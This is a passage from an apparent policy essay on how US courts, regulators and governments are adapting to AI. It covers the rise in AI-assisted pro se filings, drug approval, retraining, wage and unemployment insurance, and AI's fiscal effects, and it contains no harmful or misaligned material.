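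The Accord should bring auditors into companies a year before Illinois does, but Illinois sets rules for the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The public also knows little about the federal reviews. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the still-confidential framework behind the June executive order (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Congress had passed no equivalent of the state laws. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override them, but it had not become law as of July (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

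These few cases suggest that American government can act quickly, but it has had much more trouble making decisions that are equally fast, binding and openly explained.

### Courts

Courts cannot choose their workload, which makes them a good test of the argument that institutions lag behind AI. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers filed an average of 23,210 of these cases a year from 2005 to 2022 and 41,490 in fiscal year 2025, and their share of the total rose from about 11% to 16.8%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which uses a separate count, finds almost the same rise and puts the share at 22.3% in the last quarter of that year.

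Nobody can count AI-assisted filings directly, so Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. The true share of AI-assisted complaints could well be higher, because a plaintiff can ask a chatbot which law applies and then write the complaint in her own words.

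The pattern of cases is consistent with AI causing the surge, though neither study proves it, since everyone got access to chatbots at once, leaving no comparison group. Self-represented cases rose in nearly every part of the country. They rose sharply in areas where the main task is writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and barely moved in patent law. In Vermont they went from about 45 a year to more than 1,100, almost all from immigrants trying to make the government decide delayed applications. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution* describes the online guides behind this, which recommend drafting the complaint with a free chatbot and filing in Vermont because its court has a reputation for speed.

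Civil filings in federal courts have risen by about 14%, far less than the tenfold increase in the hypothetical housing court. But each case without a lawyer also contains more entries than before. By mid-2025, such cases generated 158% more motions, responses and orders per court in their first six months than they did before AI. Only Congress can add federal judges. State courts, which hear over 90% of civil cases and are cheaper to enter, may be under more strain, but there are no comparable counts for them.

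It is harder to judge how many of the extra cases have merit. *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) reports that judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% since. If those rates applied to every filing, the number of cases dismissed each year would have risen from about 13,900 to about 26,100, and the number not dismissed from about 9,300 to about 15,400. By this rough estimate, judges dismiss about two of every three additional cases. Cohen-Sasson found a larger gap between complaints that looked AI-written, of which judges dismissed 61.1%, and the others, of which they dismissed 53.6%. The apparently AI-written complaints also won no more often.

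Patrick Schiltz, a chief judge in Minnesota, calls the AI-driven rise in filings by people without lawyers an existential threat to the federal courts. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, a software manager who is suing without a lawyer, and whose first language is not English, calls AI "a game changer". Both are plausibly right, because the courts were coping with demand partly by making it difficult to bring a case.

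Individual judges have responded quickly. Schiltz told one man, who had padded a hopeless complaint with 50 extra AI-assisted documents, that the court would shred anything further he sent. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing for himself in his case after he flooded it with documents (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned litigants in October that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). These measures deal with one person at a time, and most of the surge does not come from serial litigants. Cohen-Sasson found that people who filed AI-written complaints were more likely than others to be filing for the first time.

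Some courts have changed their rules too. Florida's Supreme Court now requires anyone who files a document to certify that the cases it cites exist (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). New York's courts have an interim policy on AI for their own staff, included in the annual report of their Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence (2026).

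Federal rules change much more slowly. A suggestion to let self-represented people file electronically dates from 2020, judging by its reference number, but federal rule-makers didn't put it out for public comment until August 2026. The comment period runs until February 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Usha Jain (20-AP-C)*. The proposal, now in the Judicial Conference's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026), is sensible, but it predates ChatGPT and would make it even easier to send a court hundreds of pages.

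### Drug approval

Amodei uses drug approval as his example of slow regulation. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system, and he expects AI to "jam or overload" that system with new candidates. He therefore wants regulators to speed up approval of medicines that AI helps to discover, while slowing down AI models themselves.

The seven to eight years include both the clinical trials, which drug companies run, and the time officials spend reading the results. Hiring more reviewers can shorten only the second part. If an agency can assess 100 applications a year and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a year until the agency adds staff. But a trial that has to follow patients for three years to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks will take that long however many reviewers there are.

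Most of Amodei's reforms concern clinical trials. One is the synthetic control arm, in which researchers compare treated patients with the records of similar past patients instead of recruiting a placebo group. A trial that needed 600 volunteers might then need 300. The risk is that people who volunteer for trials may be healthier than the people in the records, which would make the drug look better than it is. He also wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity or dosage. This would take little effort and would avoid years of argument if the predictions become good enough.

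Some of the delay in drug approval is deliberate, since regulators assume that many drug candidates are useless or harmful, as many are. Amodei thinks AI will make that assumption out of date. Until drugs designed with AI have a record of success in patients, an agency has little basis for relaxing it.

### When government is fast enough

Governments have also paid people quickly in an emergency. President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020 and signed a relief act two weeks later. Payments of up to $1,200 per adult began to reach bank accounts about two weeks after that. They could go out this fast because the tax authority already had bank details for millions of households. People missing from its records waited longer. A government that wanted to support displaced workers could move just as fast, if it could tell who they were. But it is much easier to see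 that a restaurant has closed in a pandemic than that a firm has stopped hiring junior analysts because of software.

Legislators often don't need to pass a new law, because existing law already covers new conduct. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal money commits fraud. Judges in the Eastern District of Virginia have declined to write special orders about AI and instead punish lawyers who cite cases that don't exist, as Baker Botts (2026) reports. The committee that writes federal evidence rules also decided in May not to go ahead with rules on AI-generated evidence. The order to Anthropic also used an existing power, and it is a warning that a general power can reach new conduct quickly but may fit it badly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

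Slowness also protects people from the state, as Weyl and colleagues argue, although this is in tension with their complaint about lag. Building a case against someone used to take months, which limited how many people a vindictive official could pursue. If AI does the work in an afternoon, the official can investigate every critic at once. Weyl and colleagues conclude that checks on the executive have to speed up as the executive does, which is a more precise recommendation than speeding up institutions in general.

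### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge described a problem that underlies these disputes. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is difficult.

Suppose a school district tries an AI tutor with 500 pupils. The district could easily drop it, but nobody can tell yet whether it weakens the pupils' reading. Five years later the evidence is clear, and by then 50,000 pupils use the tutor, teachers have built their lessons around it and the district has sold the old textbooks.

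AI shortens the time between those two moments, which is the core of Amodei's worry. But late control is technically easy when a company runs the model on its own computers. Anthropic switched off two leading models in an evening, whereas nobody could have switched off the motor car in 1950. Late control is close to impossible when anyone can download the model, because copies stay on thousands of machines. Even a company that can switch a model off has customers who now depend on it. Anthropic objected to the order partly because hundreds of millions of people used the model.

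Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to avoid relying on forecasts. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 fit this advice reasonably well, since they place little burden on companies and give officials information they would need to write stricter rules later. But these laws do not stop a dangerous release, a tradeoff Amodei accepted in 2023 and no longer accepts.

### Proposals for public capacity

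Weyl and colleagues want governments to invest in their own ability to keep up with AI. Their proposals are mostly cheap, and there is little evidence for or against most of them.

One proposal is to keep permanent audit trails for decisions that governments make with AI. If a benefits office refuses a disabled man's claim, the trail would record the data the system used, the version of the model and the official who approved the result, so that a tribunal could see whether anybody had properly reviewed the claim. Storing these records is easier than finding people with the time to read them and the power to act on them. If an office refuses 10,000 claims a month, a tribunal sees only the few that people appeal. A legislature would learn more by having its staff check a random sample. Two hundred records could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about four percentage points.

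One proposal for courts is to have AI screen cases under human supervision. Suppose a court receives 1,000 complaints, of which judges would dismiss 630, in line with the recent rate, and the software sorts 90% of each kind correctly. It would mark 604 for dismissal, including 37 that judges would have let proceed. A judge who read all 604 carefully would save little work, and one who skimmed them could wrongly dismiss as many as 37 valid cases. It would be safer to use the software to rank cases by urgency, or to tell people before they file that they have the wrong court.

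Shah and Levy suggest other remedies, such as sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who don't need lifetime appointments, or creating a lower tier of court that works mostly with AI. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that a group of judges in a new Judicial AI Consortium would also rather change how courts manage cases than restrict the people who bring them. Weyl and colleagues propose free public legal models that citizens could use to challenge the state, but this would add to judges' work, since every challenge would need a judge.

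Congress had its own technical advisers until 1995, when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost around $20 million a year. Weyl and colleagues want legislatures to rebuild that expertise. California's experience is mildly encouraging, since a bill that followed expert advice passed easily after an earlier one had failed. But expert staff help most when legislators lack information. New York weakened its law because companies lobbied, and Trump delayed his order because he cared more about staying ahead. Better reports might not have changed either decision. The case for such an office is that it would be cheap and useful whichever forecast of AI turns out right.

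Weyl and colleagues also propose proof-of-personhood credentials, which would let people prove anonymously that they are real. European pilot schemes already use related technical standards for educational certificates and health care. The credentials would help against fake accounts and invented benefit claimants, but they would not help the federal courts, where real people are filing the complaints. Adoption is also a problem, because banks won't accept a credential that few customers hold, and customers won't get one until banks accept it. Weyl and colleagues suggest that funders guarantee demand in advance, as the American government did for Covid vaccines. That approach seems to suit credentials better than it suits most of their twelve challenges.

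The last proposal is to exchange staff between government, companies and research laboratories. The United States has done this for decades under its Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the UK AI Security Institute has done it more recently. Exchanges are the quickest way to get expertise into an agency. The risk is that a borrowed engineer may end up assessing a product of the company she will return to. The June order also shows that expertise may have little influence. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, so some officials already knew the model well when the order was issued.

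### Five successful precedents

Weyl and colleagues support the case for large coordinated investment with five historical examples, and observe that in each a coalition combined abilities that no single actor had. But they chose the examples because they had worked, and failed efforts may have had coalitions too. The "smart cities" projects had broad coalitions, and most of them struggled, as Weyl and colleagues acknowledge. To find out whether coalitions make the difference, one would need to select reform attempts without knowing how they ended, then compare those that had a coalition with those that did not.

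The examples also differ more than the list suggests. During the Progressive Era, around 1900, the United States gained antitrust enforcement, a professional civil service and direct election of senators. But Ogburn found that accident law was decades late in this same period, so the era is evidence of slow adjustment as much as of success. It is also a poor model of "mass democracy", because Southern states were then taking the vote away from most of their Black citizens.

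At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 countries agreed on fixed exchange rates and founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. They were responding to depression and war more than to any technology. The boom that followed had other causes too, including postwar rebuilding, and economists still argue about why its gains reached ordinary workers.

ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, is a good example of rules developing well alongside a technology. From 1969, its engineers settled technical standards through open documents that anyone could comment on. But they were a small group who mostly wanted the same thing, a network that worked. Deciding who pays to support displaced workers is a different kind of problem because someone has to bear the cost.

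India and Taiwan are closer to the present case. India Stack, a set of public digital services, gave more than 1.3 billion people a biometric identity and helped hundreds of millions get access to banking. Taiwan used software called Pol.is to find statements on which opposing groups agreed, and later made this sort of consultation a routine part of government. Both countries moved quickly, but Taiwan is small and under constant pressure from a much larger neighbour, and consulting people does not oblige a government to do what they say.

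Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that India's identity system has failed some people. Those it did not recognise lost food rations and pensions, and the losses fell most heavily on low-caste, tribal and migrant communities. At India's scale, even a 1% failure rate would affect 13 million people. Proof-of-personhood credentials could exclude people in the same way if public services came to depend on them.

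At least three of the five examples followed a shock that everyone could see. Bretton Woods came after the Depression and during the Second World War, the agency behind ARPANET was created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Taiwan's reforms came after protesters occupied the parliament for three weeks. Weyl and colleagues are asking governments to act before the shock arrives, and their precedents offer little help with that. India Stack is their closest example of a large system that a government built without such a shock.

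## Helping workers change jobs

A government that won't spend much before a shock could still decide in advance how it would respond. Anthropic (2026) recommends this in its Economic Policy Framework for the United States, released in June. The framework matches measures to three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Training grants, wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for firms that keep staff, capital accounts |
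| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks (about 25% in the 1930s) | Lasting income support, moving towards the same payment for everyone, new taxes |

Anthropic sells the technology that may cause the job losses, so it has an interest in remedies that governments pay for and that don't reduce its sales. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter from a non-profit that helps governments plan for AI, complains that the government ends up paying. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it discusses new taxes only for the highest level of unemployment and doesn't yet endorse any.

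Alongside the framework, Amodei's company pledged $350 million, of which $200 million will pay for trials and evaluations of policies. According to Whiteboard Advisors, the other $150 million will train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them at non-profits for a year, which works out at $150,000 each. The research money could matter more, because the evidence on several of these measures is limited.

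One drawback of using the unemployment rate as the main trigger is that it falls when unemployed people stop looking for work. Suppose a town has 100 people working or looking for work, and 10 of them are unemployed. If four of the ten stop looking, they no longer count, and the rate falls from 10% to about 6%, although nobody has found a job. Windfall Trust suggests watching hiring and the share of people in the labour force instead. Anthropic also wants governments to watch that share, along with wages and the labour share of income, but it doesn't say what levels would trigger a response.

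Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts measures by what they do. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" push employers and workers towards safer choices, "buffers" reduce the harm to people who lose out, and "shifts" change the role of paid work itself, for example through a shorter working week. This suits uneven change better than Anthropic's approach, because a city whose call centres have all closed may need buffers while national unemployment is still 5%. The advantage of Anthropic's approach is that legislators can write a number into a law, so that help arrives without another vote.

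### Training

Retraining is the most popular remedy, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than any other. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at Anthropic, reviewed 56 randomised American studies in a paper published by the company. In these studies, applicants were offered places at random, so later differences between those who got an offer and those who didn't should come from the programme.

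On average, offering someone a place in a programme raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

A million places would therefore cost $13 billion and put 20,000 to 30,000 more people in work. If their jobs paid $30,000 a year, their pay would account for $600 to $900 of the $1,000 average gain, leaving little for the other participants. Workshift, a news site about education and work, quotes the review's conclusion that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), an Inter-American Development Bank review of 40 programmes, has almost the same result, a rise of 2.6 percentage points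 in the chance of finding a job.

A few "sector programmes" do much better. These train people for one industry that is short of workers, and employers help decide what to teach. Workshift reports that the best of them, including Year Up, Project QUEST and Per Scholas, raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. Workshift reports elsewhere that they cost between $10,000 and $45,000 a person.

Attempts to copy these programmes have often failed. One reason is that a programme may need years to build relationships with local employers and learn which skills they will want. Another is that these programmes screen applicants intensively. If a programme accepts 20 of every 100 applicants, its results are a poor guide to what would happen to the other 80. A trial also can't easily detect whether a newly trained technician got a job that an untrained applicant would otherwise have had.

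Most people in the 56 studies were young or on low incomes, and they spent about six months training for work such as welding, IT support or nursing assistance. A course that helps a warehouse worker become a welder would leave an accountant who lost a $90,000 job far below her old pay. Roodman and Massenkoff think skilled professionals may need years of retraining to earn what they did before.

The existing public system rarely moves people into jobs less exposed to automation. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 for the main federal workforce programme. They measured whether participants' pay recovered and whether their new work was less routine. Many participants returned to their old field. Pay recovered, but people tend to enter such programmes when their pay is unusually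 low, so some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway.

Jacobs and Canedy stress that their findings apply only to this programme as it now runs. Very few participants got formal retraining, so the results are better evidence on job centres than on classroom training. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes had the highest success rate, though this may partly reflect employers choosing whom to take on.

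Training also seems to work best when jobs are plentiful and workers need it least. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million spells of training in the same federal system and found that the gains in earnings came mostly from years when employers were short of staff. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people who retrained for occupations highly exposed to AI gained less than those who chose less exposed ones. In Anthropic's 10% scenario, a retrained worker would compete with many other people for few vacancies.

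Roodman and Massenkoff want funders to expand one leading programme quickly for a particular group of workers and measure the results. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends spreading the money over several approaches, because nobody knows which will suit AI. A rapid expansion would show whether a good programme stays good when it is ten times larger, which small trials can't show. If the expansion went badly, though, the country would have lost several years.

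### Wage insurance

Wage insurance supplements the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 or over under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half of the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A machinist who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Without the subsidy, she might have held out for a better offer, and people who stay unemployed for a long time tend to earn less afterwards.

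Economists could use the age limit to measure the effect, because workers aged 49 and 51 from the same factory are otherwise much alike. Hyman, Kovak and Leive's *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) uses records of 76,500 workers who had left about 1,000 firms. Eligibility raised the chance of being in work by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect on employment had disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, a gain of 26%. Eligible workers didn't end up in worse jobs than ineligible ones.

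Workers eligible for wage insurance had a first spell out of work that was about three months shorter, according to NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. The government recovered the cost of the program because these workers paid more tax and drew less in unemployment benefits.

These results are much better than those for training, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The workers under 50 were still in Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered them longer unemployment benefits and generally required them to train. People in training usually don't work full-time, so part of the early gap probably reflects how slowly the standard programme returned people to work. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and the programme's training may have similar long-run effects.

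A national scheme could also lower what employers pay. If most applicants for a $20-an-hour warehouse job receive a subsidy, the employer may be able to fill it at $18, in which case part of the subsidy goes to the employer. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence from Canada and Germany is less encouraging than the American results.

Wage insurance does nothing for graduates who have never had a job, because they have no earlier wage to insure. So far, the evidence of harm from AI is strongest for young people looking for their first job.

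### Proving what caused a job loss

Trade Adjustment Assistance shows what can go wrong when a programme helps only people who lost their jobs for a particular reason. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces the programme's history from 1962. Workers at first had to show that imports caused by trade agreements were the main reason they lost their jobs. In more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received.

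Congress later loosened the rules, but the programme still missed most of the people it was meant to help. It covered about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training, while the China shock eliminated up to 2 million jobs. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

Evaluations disagree about whether it helped the people it did reach. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Benjamin Hyman, one of the wage insurance researchers, later found that participants who retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 while training. He compared workers whose applications went to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones, an assignment that was nearly random. Mathematica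 followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession, and participants had nearly caught up with other unemployed workers by the end. Its study therefore counted most of the cost of training but few of the later gains.

It would be even harder to prove that AI caused a job loss. A translation agency might cut staff because it uses AI, because its clients do, or because a recession has reduced orders, and a laid-off translator has no way to find out which. A programme could avoid the problem by covering everyone in certain occupations. But then a laid-off bank analyst would get generous help while a cleaner who lost her job for another reason got much less.

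Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for particular groups. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also argues for general programmes, on the grounds that nobody knows whom AI will hit.

### Unemployment insurance

The main general programme is unemployment insurance, which Congress designed in 1935 with mass layoffs in mind. Employers pay for it through a payroll tax that rises when they lay people off. According to an opinion piece in The Japan Times (2023), officials wanted to discourage layoffs because they thought they couldn't afford to pay everyone without a job.

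This design works badly when jobs disappear gradually. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts and each year replaces the ten who leave for other jobs. If AI lets it stop hiring, it has 70 analysts after three years. It has laid nobody off, so its tax doesn't go up. Nobody claims benefits either, because the people who left have other jobs and the thirty graduates the firm would have hired don't qualify without a record of earnings.

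People who lose a job often get little support. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* identifies narrow eligibility, low payments and short duration as the main problems with unemployment insurance. Freelancers and gig workers usually don't qualify. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have been eligible hadn't applied.

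Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay them for no more than 12. The training courses in the 56 studies took about six months, so a Floridian who enrolled on her first day out of work would run out of benefits before the course was half over. According to Whiteboard Advisors, more than 1.8 million Americans, about a quarter of the unemployed, have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, and most states would have stopped paying them by then.

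Since 1970 a federal programme has extended unemployment benefits by 13 to 20 weeks in states where unemployment is high, but its triggers work so badly that Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. Anthropic wants an automatic extension with the same rule in every state. It also wants states to replace old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. Both changes are sensible and would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

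For people who have never worked, Anthropic proposes separate payments after a period of documented job search, but only in the 10% scenario. If AI mainly leads firms to hire fewer beginners, as the payroll data suggest, this help would come only after unemployment had doubled.

Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The worry is reasonable in principle, because a benefit that ends when someone takes a job makes the job less attractive. Research on California from 2000 to 2020 found little such effect, and Anthropic cites similar findings for the Great Recession and the pandemic. But those findings come partly from periods when there were few jobs to turn down, so they are weaker evidence about long-lasting benefits when unemployment is 5%.

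Displacement may also be less gradual than in the analysts' example. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. Firms may put off replacing people while business is good and do it all at once when sales fall. Unemployment insurance would then reach many more of the people affected, but states would have very little time to improve it once the recession began.

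### Credentials, licences and job matching

Some workers could change jobs without much training if employers knew what they could do. A payroll clerk who has taught herself to manage a database, for example, has a skill that her job title doesn't show and that a software firm can't quickly check. A portable credential would be a digital record of that skill, signed by her old employer or a college, which she could keep on her phone and show to anyone. Workshift reports that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation plan to develop records like this, along with tools that link training programmes to the jobs people get afterwards.

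Governments and foundations would pay for the credentials, and the cost is small compared with $13,000 per person for training. There is little evidence yet on whether credentials help people find work. The closest evidence is on job recommendation systems, which had modest effects on re-employment in evaluations in several countries. Credentials are also useful only if employers trust them, and a former employer has little reason to spend time certifying the skills of someone it has just laid off.

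Licensing rules can keep qualified people out of jobs. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certification, and a nurse or an electrician who moves to another state may have to qualify again. Anthropic proposes federal money for states that recognise each other's licences or make licences quicker to get. It cites research finding that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without enough benefit to make up for it. Licensed workers will probably oppose these changes, since the current rules protect their pay.

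### Denmark and France

Many American reformers admire Denmark's "Golden Triangle", which Brookings describes as a combination of easy hiring and firing, generous unemployment benefits, and active help with finding work or retraining. Workers can accept easy firing because the state supports them well afterwards, and the state can afford generous benefits only if most people return to work soon. American employers can already dismiss staff easily, but to copy the model the United States would have to add the generous benefits and the help with finding work or retraining. It spends a much smaller share of its economy on training than other rich countries do.

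The number of apprentices in France more than doubled in five years, to 1 million, according to Workshift's summary of a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser. The government paid a large subsidy for each apprentice and set up industry councils, and most of the growth was in higher education. Lipson considers apprenticeship one of the safest bets for the United States, but warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway.

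The figure of a million apprentices measures take-up, but not how much more the apprentices went on to earn. Permanent hiring of young people in exposed French occupations fell despite the expansion, although it might have fallen further without it.

### Slowing displacement

The other measures help people after their work has changed or disappeared. Some governments and companies have also considered slowing the change itself.

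Anthropic proposes tax credits lasting several years for firms that adopt AI but move their staff into substantially different roles. The government would also pay for jobs that were never in danger. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks and would keep 80 of them without any credit. With a credit of $5,000 a year for each clerk it keeps, it keeps 90. The government then pays $450,000 a year to save ten jobs, or $45,000 per job. Anthropic concedes that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. Windfall Trust adds that the credits protect people who already have jobs, when the first sign of trouble is that firms stop hiring.

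Germany has a related scheme called *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, in which the state makes up part of the pay that workers lose when their firm cuts their hours instead of laying them off. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. It makes sense for a car maker to keep its workers when orders collapse in 2008 if it will need them again in 2010. But if AI has permanently taken over a clerk's work, the subsidy only delays the clerk's search for another job. Anthropic similarly says that some of its own proposals could do harm if the change proves permanent.

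American states have mostly used bans. In 2025 Illinois banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI, and legislators elsewhere have introduced similar bills. New York has bills that would tax or withhold subsidies from companies that replace workers. Brookings notes that some of these laws aim at safety as much as at jobs. They also have drawbacks for customers. A ban on AI therapists protects therapists' incomes and some vulnerable patients, but it doesn't help people who can't afford a therapist.

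Anthropic says it would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption exceeds the economy's ability to adapt, at around 10% unemployment. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the rest. Anthropic's statement covers how firms roll out AI and how fast they displace workers, which is narrower than the support for slowing AI development that Windfall Trust attributes to it. Under such rules, a developer could keep building stronger models while its customers faced limits on replacing staff with them.

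Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, opposes slowing development as an answer to job losses. She runs a $500 million fund to help workers through the transition, and Anthropic is one of its partners, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. The usual objection to delay is that it postpones the gains for everyone. Suppose a new system would save customers and owners $100 million a year and cost clerks $30 million a year in lost pay. Each year of delay would cost society a net $70 million. The delay would be worthwhile only if a dollar lost by a clerk counts for more than three times as much as a dollar gained by somebody else, or if the extra year lets many of the clerks find other work. In Levy Yeyati's model, a slower rollout leaves far fewer people permanently out of the labour force, which suggests that the extra time could help many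 clerks.

Anthropic also cites work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that governments should steer a disruptive technology or stage its introduction when they can redistribute income only imperfectly. If the government could reliably take $30 million of the gain and give it to the clerks, it would have no reason to wait. Trade Adjustment Assistance reached only a small share of the people it was meant for, so a government with a similar record has a stronger case for slowing down than one with a system like Denmark's.

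The timing in Anthropic's plan weakens this case because of the Collingridge dilemma. At 10% unemployment, a rule about the pace of displacement would do little for workers firms had already laid off, but a government that acted earlier would have to do so while unemployment still looked normal.

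## Taxing and sharing AI profits

Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, such as income and payroll taxes. If AI moves income from workers to owners, the government could have less to spend on wage insurance, training and longer unemployment benefits just when more people need them.

### Why revenue depends on pay

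Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and owners receive 40, and the government taxes pay at 25% and capital income at 15%. It collects 15 from workers and 6 from owners, for a total of 21. AI then raises output to 110, but pay falls to 45 and owners' income rises to 65. The government collects 11.25 from workers and 9.75 from owners, which is still 21, although the economy is 10% larger. If pay had stayed at 60 and owners had received 50, revenue would have risen to 22.5. So revenue grows more slowly than the economy when the gains go to owners, but it stops growing only if total pay falls substantially.

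Raising tax rates on pay works only up to a point. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by Anton Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks as taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, taxes on work can raise at most 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 26% when it receives 70%, and under 10% when it receives 90%. The United States collects far less than 46% today, so its revenue would still be well below the ceiling after a moderate fall in the labour share. If capital received 90% of income, taxes on work could not pay for what the government does now.

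AI companies have added little to tax revenue so far. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some of these breaks, such as deducting the full cost of new equipment at once, delay tax rather than cancel it.

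### Four scenarios for federal debt

The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to grow from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% thirty years later. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate how AI would change that path in four scenarios if Congress left current policies alone, but they don't say how likely each scenario is.

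| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Who gets the extra income | Fall in number of workers | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | +16% | 136% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | +16% | 126% |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 2% | +16% | 126% |
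| Capital wins | 1 point | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 6% | +35% | 126% |

Debt ends up below the official projection in every scenario, so AI need not cause a fiscal crisis, though debt still rises from today's level. Rising inequality helps the budget a little, because the richest fifth pay 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for the average household.

In the "capital wins" scenario, AI adds twice as much to yearly productivity growth as in the other scenarios, but government debt ends up the same as in the two unequal ones. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect only about 15% of the extra capital income. If the richest fifth received the same gains as a mixture of pay and capital income, debt would fall to 81% of GDP. The light taxation of capital therefore adds 45% of GDP to the debt.

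Even the improvement in debt depends largely on spending failing to keep up with the economy. In the "everyone gains" scenario, debt is 39 points lower than projected, with 30 of those points coming from this lag and only 2 from higher revenue. Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages, so they would keep their buying power but fall behind workers' incomes. Congress has usually kept most other spending roughly in line with GDP, and if it did so again, much of the improvement in debt would disappear.

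The scenarios are also mild by the standards of this debate. In the "capital wins" scenario, the economy is 35% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, whereas in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario AI adds 32% by 2030. Dynan and colleagues also assume that other workers or machines do the work of people who lose their jobs, so job losses have almost no effect on the debt.

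### Taxing profits and capital gains

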